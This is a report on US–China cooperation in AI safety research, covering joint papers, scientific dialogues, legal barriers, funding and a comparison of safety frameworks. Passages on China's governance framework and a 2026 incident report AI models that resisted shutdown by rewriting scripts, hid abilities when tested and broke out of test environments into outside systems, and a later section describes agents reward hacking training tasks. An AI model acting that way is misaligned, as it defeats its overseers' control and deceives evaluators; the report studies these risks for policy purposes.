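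There is less evidence for the years since. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors between 2020 and 2024 to a decline in US-Chinese collaboration. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found authors from both countries on 134 of 4,497 NeurIPS papers in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025. WIRED calls this fairly constant, though the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. The journalist had an AI coding model search the author lists and checked as many results as he could by hand, so missed papers could explain the difference. If Chinese authors wrote about two-fifths of the 2025 papers, roughly one in 15 of their papers had a co-author at an American institution.

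These counts are based on each author's employer. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, of whom 100 were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions. When one of them writes a paper with a colleague at the same institution, it counts as purely American.

The decline may have causes other than politics. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that the internationally co-authored share of Chinese papers fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Restrictions on sensitive technology should have affected engineering more than psychology. The paper therefore puts more weight on the growth of Chinese science, which gives researchers more potential co-authors at home. This is a good argument against export controls as the main cause, but a weaker one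 against policies that frightened scientists in every field. The pandemic, which closed borders during the same years, is another possible cause.

Nobody appears to have published a count of joint papers on AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one, but it counts joint articles in both totals and doesn't give their number. It also defines safety very broadly. The Chinese total averages about 94 articles a month, while Concordia AI counted fewer than 15 a month on frontier safety in early 2024. Concordia AI's database would be better for counting joint papers because it covers only frontier work.

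### What they have written

In one joint technical paper from 2025, researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon found that many methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model only suppress it. A few interested people can write such a paper using open models, without any institution having to take a position.

Joint work on governance is more delicate. In November 2025, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, with contributions from around 40 Chinese and international experts. They proposed a global, UN-centred framework for managing frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. China's internet regulator organises the conference, so the report was more likely than most to reach officials. But Beijing already wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, and a sceptic could say that the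 foreign contributors had lent credibility to its position.

Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) describes how doubts about independence limit joint projects. Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or the state's. The problem is much smaller for experiments, which others can repeat.

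### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior scientists from both communities have met since October 2023. The first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England, produced that autumn's joint letter. Meetings followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and China Focus lists a fifth in London.

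Many participants return to the dialogues repeatedly. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins as signatories of the first three statements. Both also attended the Shanghai meeting, where the Chinese participants included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zhou Bowen, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

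In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines for AI. Two of them concerned AI copying itself without human help and AI helping people develop weapons. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 asked developers to give assurances of safety, called for verifiable global red lines, and urged investment in AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes a change of tone. Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control.

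The signatories included Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun. But most of the prominent signatories came from universities and policy institutes, and few of them could do more than recommend that a developer prove its model safe.

The Shanghai meeting did bring scientists into contact with senior officials. Around the same time, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Yao and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, joined him. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. The official summaries mention safety but not the specific risks discussed, and Concordia AI can only infer from Hinton's speeches that loss of control came up.

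### Two reports with Chinese and Western authors

Singapore has twice brought researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, had 88 signatories from 11 countries. The second had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and drew on a meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Brian Tse, Xue Lan, Yao and Zhou sat on the steering committee, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of three lead writers.

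The list includes staff from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and from CAICT, the Chinese government's testing institute, but nobody from an American government body. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, which make several of the strongest open-weight models, are also absent. Their absence matters because the 2026 edition makes the safety of such models a priority. It recommends that developers find the worst a model could do by retraining it for harmful purposes before release, and that they look for ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that users cannot easily restore it.

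The other priorities include tests that still work when a model recognises them, and ways to check oversight that developers have handed to AI. The new edition adds a fourth area of research, on how society can withstand attacks and failures that nobody prevented. Experts from rival companies and countries apparently had little trouble agreeing on this agenda. But the report acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers lack the incentives to use them, a problem that a shared research agenda does not fix.

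The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua are senior advisers to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is one of its writers. The report's list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, though the list may be incomplete.

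Chinese companies were less involved. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but no Chinese developer is listed as an industry reviewer. A Chinese official can learn from the report what a broad group of scientists believes, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had no chance to correct it. Companies that have had to respond to the evidence are more likely to act on it, so Chinese developers should be invited to review the next edition.

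### Twelve rounds with Tsinghua

The longest-running channel is a Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In Track 2 dialogues, private experts, often former officials, talk without committing their governments. This one began in October 2019 and has had 12 rounds with nearly 40 experts, according to China Focus. Private foundations fund it.

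David Edelman, an American participant in unofficial talks who used to work in government, explains their purpose in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every problem. Outside experts can explore where two policies might overlap, and governments can use the result or deny any connection with it. Edelman doesn't think such talks have better access than official ones, and hopes only that they contribute better ideas. Sheehan suggests a similar division of labour, with private talks covering the less sensitive subjects.

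Ryan Hass, who leads the American side's institute at Brookings, says progress is "very jagged" and whole meetings can seem to achieve nothing. He calls the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Private experts who have met for seven years can at least warn officials about such misunderstandings.

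The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two teams published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It doesn't require either country to adopt the other's definitions, which is sensible when a word like *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security". But China Focus finds no mechanism that would carry the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. The glossary can prevent confusion among people who have read it, but few people in Washington may have done so.

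### The Shanghai forum and the Tsinghua hub

Concordia AI holds the main recurring meeting on frontier safety in China, at WAIC. Speakers at its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum in July 2026 included Bengio, Xue Lan, Zhou, former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson and the UN's Amandeep Singh Gill. Concordia AI lists the forum's subjects as open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. Tse told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and the danger frontier models pose to critical infrastructure.

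A public forum reaches people who would never attend a closed dialogue, but speakers there are less likely to admit what went wrong at their own laboratory. In 2025, Concordia AI held a more private event around WAIC with Tsinghua, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment, on early warning and crisis coordination. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

The safety hub that opened in Beijing a few days before WAIC 2026 could matter more in the long run. Tsinghua's College of AI wants to do something similar to Western hubs such as Constellation and LISA, which give safety researchers from different organisations a place to work side by side. According to The Cognitive Revolution, speakers at the launch counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and planned to send students abroad and host foreign residents. The founding board includes a European professor who is moving to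 Beijing.

Residents who share an office for months learn which experiments failed and whose judgement to trust, which they could not learn from two days of speeches. Unlike the organisations it is modelled on, the hub belongs to a leading state university. This gives it prestige and students, but a researcher with an unpopular idea may find it less welcoming than an independent non-profit. Its first test will be how many foreign residents it hosts and whether its own students get visas to go abroad.

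### American rules

American export law does not restrict most open research. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempt published information and "fundamental research" that scientists intend to publish. An American and a Chinese professor who study jailbreaks together and plan to post the results will usually not need a licence.

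American companies may need an export license to share technology they keep private with Chinese researchers. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen counts as exporting it to China, even if both people are in California. The law therefore most restricts discussion of unpublished methods and results, where direct contact would teach researchers the most.

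The research-security rules apply to scientists with federal funding. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, requires them to disclose foreign positions and funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 excludes members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. Neither forbids writing a paper with someone at Tsinghua, but an incomplete disclosure can damage a career. Many scientists also remember the China Initiative. Gallo and colleagues recount how the US government used it to investigate Chinese researchers in America from 2018 to 2022. Cautious professors may therefore decide against adding a Chinese co-author to avoid the paperwork.

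Visas are a problem mainly for students and younger researchers. Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed in May 2020 under the Immigration and Nationality Act, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion". The US government does not publish a list of those institutions, so applicants may not know beforehand whether the rule covers them. Sanctions can also hinder publication, as they did in the NeurIPS dispute that The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes.

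### Chinese rules

China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires a security assessment before "important data", a category that regulators define sector by sector, leaves the country. Rules from March 2024 exempt data produced in academic cooperation unless it contains personal information or important data. Test scores for a public model should therefore be easy to send abroad. Records of a real attack on a Chinese power company probably would not be, and neither would users' conversations with a chatbot. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law gives researchers another reason for caution, because it widens the definition of espionage to cover documents and data that concern national security, even if they are not state secrets.

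Staff of public universities and state laboratories, who do most of China's safety research, generally need their employer's approval for work trips abroad. The 2012 Exit and Entry Administration Law lets the authorities stop citizens who might endanger national security from leaving the country. In February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

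Chinese experts have still met foreigners elsewhere despite these limits. Staff from Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Lab contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and Xiao Qian shared a stage with Edelman in Geneva that summer. Travel rules may explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot are missing from the Singapore list of contributors, but the companies may also have been uninterested or not invited.

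The barriers on both sides hinder exchanges of unpublished evidence much more than ordinary papers. Researchers can avoid visa problems by meeting in Singapore, but that does not remove the legal barriers to sharing a company's incident logs.

### Did the dialogues change policy?

The Beijing red lines are a good test of the scientists' influence because some of the same dangers, such as self-replication and help with weapons, appear in the early technical document behind China's basic security standard for generative AI. TC260 issued that document at the end of February 2024, shortly before the scientists met in Beijing, so their statement cannot have been its source. The drafters may have followed the same foreign research, or heard from people who later attended the meeting. The final standard omitted these dangers despite the Beijing statement.

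The founding of CnAISDA is stronger evidence that the dialogues had influence. Singer and colleagues trace it to years of work by Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan, which developed as the three took part in international discussions of frontier risk. Its founding document, which came 11 months after the Beijing statement, called for early warning thresholds. But China also had foreign institutes to copy and diplomatic reasons to want one of its own. The three were also influential before they joined the dialogues, which was part of the reason to invite them. The dialogues probably had more effect on what CnAISDA's founders wrote about catastrophic risk than on whether the government approved the organisation.

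The idea of red lines has spread furthest through Shanghai AI Lab and DeepSeek. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their framework, which covers self-replication and strategic deception among other dangers, in the same week as the Shanghai dialogue, and DeepSeek's policy later drew on it. Western developers had published similar frameworks, so the two organisations could have learned much of this by reading those. The best evidence that meetings helped is that some of the same people were involved in both the dialogue and the framework. Tse signed the Shanghai statement and runs Concordia AI, and Zhou's Shanghai AI Lab helped host the dialogue.

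Scientists have also adopted wording from officials, and those who do may be following policy rather than shaping it. The Global AI Governance Action Plan that WAIC released in July 2025 called for platforms for "mutually recognized" safety testing. In March 2026, Zhou asked his new TC260 working group to explore mutual recognition of evaluation results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

There is less evidence of influence in Washington. China Focus argues that the Americans who attend these dialogues and the people who brief Congress on AI work in largely separate professional circles. The governments' September 2026 proposal for an AI incident alert resembles what experts discussed at the crisis workshop in Shanghai a year earlier, but the workshop may not have prompted it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, which gave both governments an obvious reason to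 want an alert, and emergency contacts are an old idea in diplomacy.

Li proposes official liaisons between Track 2 participants and the two standards bodies, NIST and TC260. If the liaisons recorded which proposals they passed on and what the drafters did with them, it would be much easier to tell when a dialogue had changed a rule.

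## Who pays for AI safety research in China

Most Chinese AI safety researchers live on university salaries and state grants. The few who work independently struggle to find money in China, and Chinese law makes it difficult for them to accept money from abroad. Private foundations pay for the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, but foreign donors find it much harder to fund research inside China.

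### Western donors

The best-known private funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the American non-profit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start new groups that take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

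Governments and companies also fund safety research. In 2025 Britain's AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million global fund with grants of up to £1 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. The American developer Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to support safety research on open-weight models, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

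Far more money may follow, though AI safety will get only part of it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity.

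This funding would also shrink if AI companies lost much of their value. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the field's funders. He suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Many Western safety groups therefore depend on AI companies doing well, even if they don't take orders from them.

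### Chinese state money

A Chinese professor who studies deception in AI models usually has a university salary, students on stipends and a state research grant. The grant may be for machine learning in general, so its title wouldn't show that it paid for safety research. Budgets with *anquan* in their titles, meanwhile, may pay for something other than safety research. EconoTimes found no funding figures specific to AI safety.

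Some Chinese scientists were among those who, in a joint letter of October 2023, asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Without a figure for spending on AI safety research in China, it is impossible to judge whether the country meets this target.

Some general AI subsidies are easier to trace. In March 2025, the city of Shenzhen gave about 40 companies nearly 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in "training power vouchers" (训力券), up to 10 million yuan each, according to Lawfare. The vouchers subsidise computing power for training models, not safety research.

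### Nick Corvino's argument

Nick Corvino, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". His essay appeared in ChinaTalk, a newsletter where he used to work. According to EconoTimes, he argues that China has little philanthropy for this kind of work and few established full-time posts, so people who want a career in safety have few options outside large institutions. He also argues that the rules for non-profits favour established institutions, and that a safety group can try to become a business instead, but then it needs paying customers.

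Chinese donation statistics can neither confirm nor refute this. *Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data, estimates that charities and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in 2023. Of that, 14.6 billion yuan went to scientific research, with no separate figure for AI safety. If independent safety groups received a thousandth of the science money, about $2 million a year, they could pay several small teams, and the statistics would not show it.

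In China, companies contributed 77 percent of total giving and individuals only 22 percent, whereas individuals account for about two-thirds of giving in the United States. A company is less likely than a rich individual to back an idea that hardly anyone else takes seriously, because its managers have to justify the donation to other people.

Accounts from people in the field support Corvino. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, the anonymous 2023 post, describes a self-funded alignment group whose founder could not navigate Western non-profit funding. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, November 2026), the founders of a young Chinese safety group were still asking Western readers for donations or investment.

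Small groups also have trouble convincing donors who have never met them. In a 2025 funding request on Manifund, *ai safety bridge in china seed funding*, the applicants said that reputable international organisations could vouch for them, but preferred not to name those organisations publicly. They also had to answer the objection that "we should just do export control and beat them", which an applicant in London would not face.

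Corvino is probably right that technical researchers outside universities and companies are short of money, but nobody can yet say how large the shortage is. People seeking money have a reason to emphasise how little there is, and Concordia AI, which is independent and has a staff, is a partial exception. Concordia AI covered safety funding in its newsletter ten days after his essay, so the subject is at least getting attention in China.

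### What the law requires

China's Overseas NGO Law, in force since 2017, covers foreign foundations, think tanks and other non-profits. It gives them two ways to work in the country:

1. **A representative office.** The foundation first needs a Chinese government body that agrees to supervise it, and then registers with the police.
2. **A temporary activity.** A Chinese partner files the project with the police and can run it for up to a year. The partner must be a state body, a public institution such as a university, or a registered social organisation. A company does not qualify.

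Money for a temporary activity must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. A foundation that uses neither route may not carry out activities in China or pay anyone else to do so on its behalf. The law makes an exception for foreign universities and scientific institutes when they cooperate with Chinese ones, and other state rules apply to them instead.

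The Charity Law, which governs any Chinese charity that might fund safety research, accepts the promotion of science as a charitable purpose. A 2023 amendment to Article 4 requires charitable work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. The amended law also requires charities to include their cooperation with foreign organisations in their annual reports. None of this forbids research on loss of control, but it gives a cautious charity good reason to choose subjects that officials have already endorsed.

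American law has no general ban on grants to China, but the SDN list and the export rules on unpublished technology apply to grants as they do to joint research. Tax rules also require a private foundation either to establish that a foreign recipient is equivalent to an American public charity or to monitor how the recipient spends the money and report on it to the tax authorities.

A donor may decide against a grant that all these rules allow, for example to avoid bad publicity. The Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, went through papers by SAIRI, a Shanghai research institute separate from Shanghai AI Lab. The group counted 13 acknowledgements of funding from the US National Science Foundation, three from the National Institutes of Health and one from the Office of Naval Research. Such acknowledgements can embarrass a funder even though they do not prove that any money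 went to China, since they may refer to an American co-author's grant.

Coefficient Giving seems more interested in China than it used to be. In May 2026 it was hiring grantmakers with a China background and was "set to fund more in the US-China AI space", according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. The money may not go to Chinese groups. ChinaTalk's example of Coefficient Giving's earlier work is CSET, a research centre in Washington.

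### A grant to a small group in Beijing

Suppose an American foundation wants to give $200,000 to five people in Beijing who test models for dangerous cyber skills. They have registered as a company, as small Chinese groups often do because it is easier than registering as a non-profit. The foundation could consider five routes:

| Route | Is it open? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the group directly | No | The foundation would be funding work in China without registering or filing |
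| Open a representative office | In principle | Finding a government supervisor is too much work for one grant |
| File a temporary activity with a Chinese university | Yes, if a university agrees | The university controls the money and has to file again after a year |
| Fund a Western university that works with a Chinese one | Probably | The group gets money only if the Chinese university involves it |
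| Pay for members to work abroad | Yes | They need visas, and the group in Beijing loses their time |

Calling the grant a service contract might not solve the problem, because the law also bars unregistered foreign non-profits from commissioning work in China. But a foreign company could hire the group to test its products, since that would be ordinary business.

A temporary activity is the most realistic way to fund the group's work in Beijing. A professor would have to persuade the university to become the partner, and the university would file the plan at least 15 days before the activity starts. The university would then receive the money, hire the group for part of the project, and later report the spending to the police. The group would depend on the university for permission to continue.

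The research subject could be a bigger obstacle than the filing procedure. The police would review an American-funded plan to test Chinese models for hacking skills, under a law that forbids foreign non-profits from endangering national security. A university might refuse to file the plan. A project to replicate published experiments on open-weight models would be a much easier first grant, and the field needs more replications.

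### The objection to foreign money

Even a legal foreign grant could do harm. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority, "not a foreign demand". If a Chinese researcher argued for delaying a model and turned out to have an American grant, opponents could dismiss the argument without answering it. They might then also suspect safety researchers who had never taken foreign money.

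Two of the funders, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, which makes this worse. After Amodei's essay, a Chinese official could reasonably see a conflict of interest.

One reply draws on Chan's own comparison with climate change. American foundations have paid for energy and climate research in China since 1999 through the Energy Foundation, which has a registered office in Beijing. Their money did not stop China from adopting climate policy as its own. But they started when relations between the two countries were much better, and they worked on a problem whose solutions also helped Chinese industry. Republican politicians in Washington now accuse the Energy Foundation of serving Chinese interests. An AI safety donor could face suspicion in both Washington and Beijing.

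Another reply is that refusing foreign money does not bring in Chinese money. Without some early support, a Chinese donor may later find nobody to fund outside the large institutions. A few technical groups with good results could also help persuade officials that the problem is real.

As with joint papers, the objection is stronger for policy work than for experiments that a sceptic can repeat. Foreign donors should therefore start with technical research, publish every grant and let Chinese researchers choose the research questions. Donors without large holdings in American AI companies would be better placed to do this.

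### What the money encourages

In The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz calls China's lack of a non-profit safety sector the deepest structural difference between Chinese and American safety research. He describes the American sector as "permissionless" because a few unusual people can persuade one wealthy patron to fund them and then spend a decade on an unpopular idea. Chinese universities took up safety research faster than American ones, and they give researchers stable jobs and plenty of students, but their promotion rules discourage long projects on unpopular ideas.

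Chinese researchers who depend on Western grants might neglect problems that Chinese officials would be more willing to act on. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, said that funders focused on existential risk pay less attention to cyberattacks and lost jobs because they do not consider these existential, and that this way of thinking has had much less influence in China.

Regulation also affects what Chinese companies pay for. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories do little voluntary testing for frontier risks because they already have so many compliance duties. American laboratories historically had few such duties and put more effort into voluntary tests. Compliance cannot be the whole explanation, because a rich company could still hire more testers. But legal requirements affect the market for safety services, since a testing business can count on customers for assessments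 the law requires and has to persuade them to buy anything else.

CMLKevin and Sun are trying to sell a different service, in which their group's staff would work inside Chinese laboratories to find and repair flawed training tasks. Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for success on practice tasks, but an agent sometimes learns to collect the reward without doing the task. In one set that Xiaomi released, two-thirds of the tasks had leaks in the records of earlier code changes. The founders estimate that the main Chinese companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. They say project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities and consider delays too costly.

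This is a sensible choice for a group without a donor, because a laboratory has a commercial reason to fix bad training tasks. Fixing them may also make the models more capable, and the group has put off its more ambitious work on automated alignment. The founders plan to publish regular reports on the failures they find, which could be awkward when the laboratories are paying them. An outside donor could pay for the reports, so the group would not have to ask its customers to fund criticism of their own training.

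## What a shared safety standard would require, and what it would reveal

A laboratory in Shanghai and one in London can both report that a model is safe after testing it for different dangers. A shared standard would help, but people use the word "standard" for several kinds of agreement:

- common terms, so that both countries mean the same thing by "loss of control" or "serious incident";
- common tests, in which both give a model the same tasks under the same conditions;
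- common thresholds, which say what result is too dangerous and what the developer must then do;
- mutual recognition, under which each country accepts the other's results without repeating the test.

Countries can agree on terms and tests without trusting each other's results. China has adopted the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, as a national standard. But China does not belong to the arrangement under which about 30 countries, including the United States, accept each other's certificates. Even those countries generally promise to accept certificates only for the less demanding evaluations.

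A rough set of common terms for AI risks already exists. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects joint statements with American and Chinese participants, including the Bletchley Declaration, which distinguishes "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control". In September 2025, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a guide to classifying and grading AI incidents, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a common definition of an incident would help countries connect their monitoring systems. Comparing TC260's grades with a Western scale would be an easy first step because neither side would have to reveal actual incidents.

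Some tests are shared too. The framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025 uses WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench to test for biological dangers, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Both benchmarks come from the United States.

### China's official framework

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), roughly "AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released", says the internet regulator guided the work and research institutes and companies helped draft it. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 version introduced principles for grading risks. The new version pays much more attention to agents.

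The framework is not law. In a state television interview, Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies (reproduced in Chen Zhouying, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, roughly "AI safety governance gets another upgrade!"). The Carnegie Endowment thought the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. That has not always happened, since drafters dropped an early reference to deception and self-replication from China's basic standard for generative AI. The framework is therefore better evidence of what officials worry about than of what companies must do.

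Officials now worry about loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing it one of five governing principles and says AI must always remain under human control. It describes models that refused to stop working and rewrote their shutdown scripts, models that hid their abilities when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The text names no company, but the last example matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop in ways people can't foresee or control.

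Much of the framework, but not all of it, could come from a Western safety institute. Its list of safety risks includes countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The framework also treats output that breaks Chinese law as a safety failure. If the two governments adopted the list as their common vocabulary, the United States would be agreeing that its own chip controls are an AI safety risk. They would do better to take individual definitions from the framework, such as those for resisting shutdown or concealing an ability.

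Other parts of the Chinese government define AI safety differently from TC260. Richard Chen reports that an institute of the industry ministry is building a benchmark with six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Neither loss of control nor biological misuse is among them.

### Risk by risk

The closest European equivalent is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks in their most capable models: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each developer defines its own risk tiers and says when a risk would be unacceptable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful American comparison because it states its thresholds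 in plain words.

| Risk | TC260 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | EU code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Earlier versions warned that AI could spread knowledge of biological weapons | Red line if a model makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread | Developer sets tiers | "High" if a model helps people with basic training make known threats |
| Cyber misuse | Warns that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex attacks | Yellow and red lines | Developer sets tiers | "High" if a model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
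| Loss of control | Warns of resisting shutdown, deceiving testers and attacking systems unprompted | Lines for deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research | Developer sets tiers | Threshold for AI self-improvement, none for deception or self-replication |

The texts are most alike on biology. The Shanghai red line and OpenAI's "High" threshold both concern models that make it easier for more people to cause harm. At "High", OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases the model, whereas crossing a red line in the Shanghai framework can lead to limits on further development or public release. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and released it with extra safeguards. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the same month, reports that none of the models Shanghai AI Lab tested had crossed any red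 line. These results don't contradict each other, because the two developers tested different models in different ways, but they show that similar wording isn't enough to make results comparable.

Chinese officials have also become more concerned about the risks of AI in biology. In September 2026 the internet regulator drew attention to these risks and to loss of control, according to AI Safety in China.

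All four texts cover the danger of a model helping a criminal carry out a cyberattack. TC260 adds that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack someone. In July 2025, no model in the Shanghai tests had crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence. That result is now far out of date, because Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a whole network.

The widest differences are over loss of control. TC260 describes bad behaviour but sets no thresholds for it. Shanghai AI Lab has thresholds for deception and self-replication, while OpenAI, a leading American developer, lists self-replication and the undermining of safeguards only as subjects for further research. However, Shanghai AI Lab cannot make other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, follow its thresholds.

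The two countries have partly switched positions on manipulation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found little concern in Chinese documents from before mid-2024 about AI that persuades people, while American developers flagged it explicitly. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework. Three months later, Shanghai AI Lab found that most of the models it tested were in its yellow zone for persuasion.

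The Chinese and American thresholds have a common origin. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which introduced the yellow line, presents it as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's. Under those policies, a company whose system crossed a red line originally had to pause and work out how to make the system safe before continuing, as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) explains. Several American companies have since weakened those promises. A common threshold would now need a new agreement about what happens when a model crosses it, and DeepSeek's policy makes that harder because its tiers depend on how good other developers' models are.

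In November 2026 staff of Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework specifically for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai had missed its deadline for publishing its own framework, so its involvement is welcome. Its involvement would mean more if the company applied the framework to its next model and published the results.

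### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, to look for common ground between the two countries. They read the documents in the original languages, marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing them, and judged how far the two countries agreed on each.

Researchers found strong agreement on telling users how a system works, making it reliable, consulting a range of people about it, and using AI to improve safety. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations, adversarial testing and outside audits. It was weak on privacy, liability, risk assessments and the disclosure of information.

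The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities combines quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with weaker overlap on persuasion and self-replication, which the Chinese documents covered much less than the American ones. Even on weapons, the two countries approached the danger differently. CAICT, the Chinese government's testing institute, classed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The test in American policy was how much more a model would help an attacker than the internet already does. A model that repeats a dangerous recipe from a public website fails the Chinese test but may pass the American one. A model that avoids forbidden words while helping an expert solve a difficult laboratory problem could do the reverse.

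The study is already partly out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. CAICT also expanded its benchmark in February 2026 to include deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

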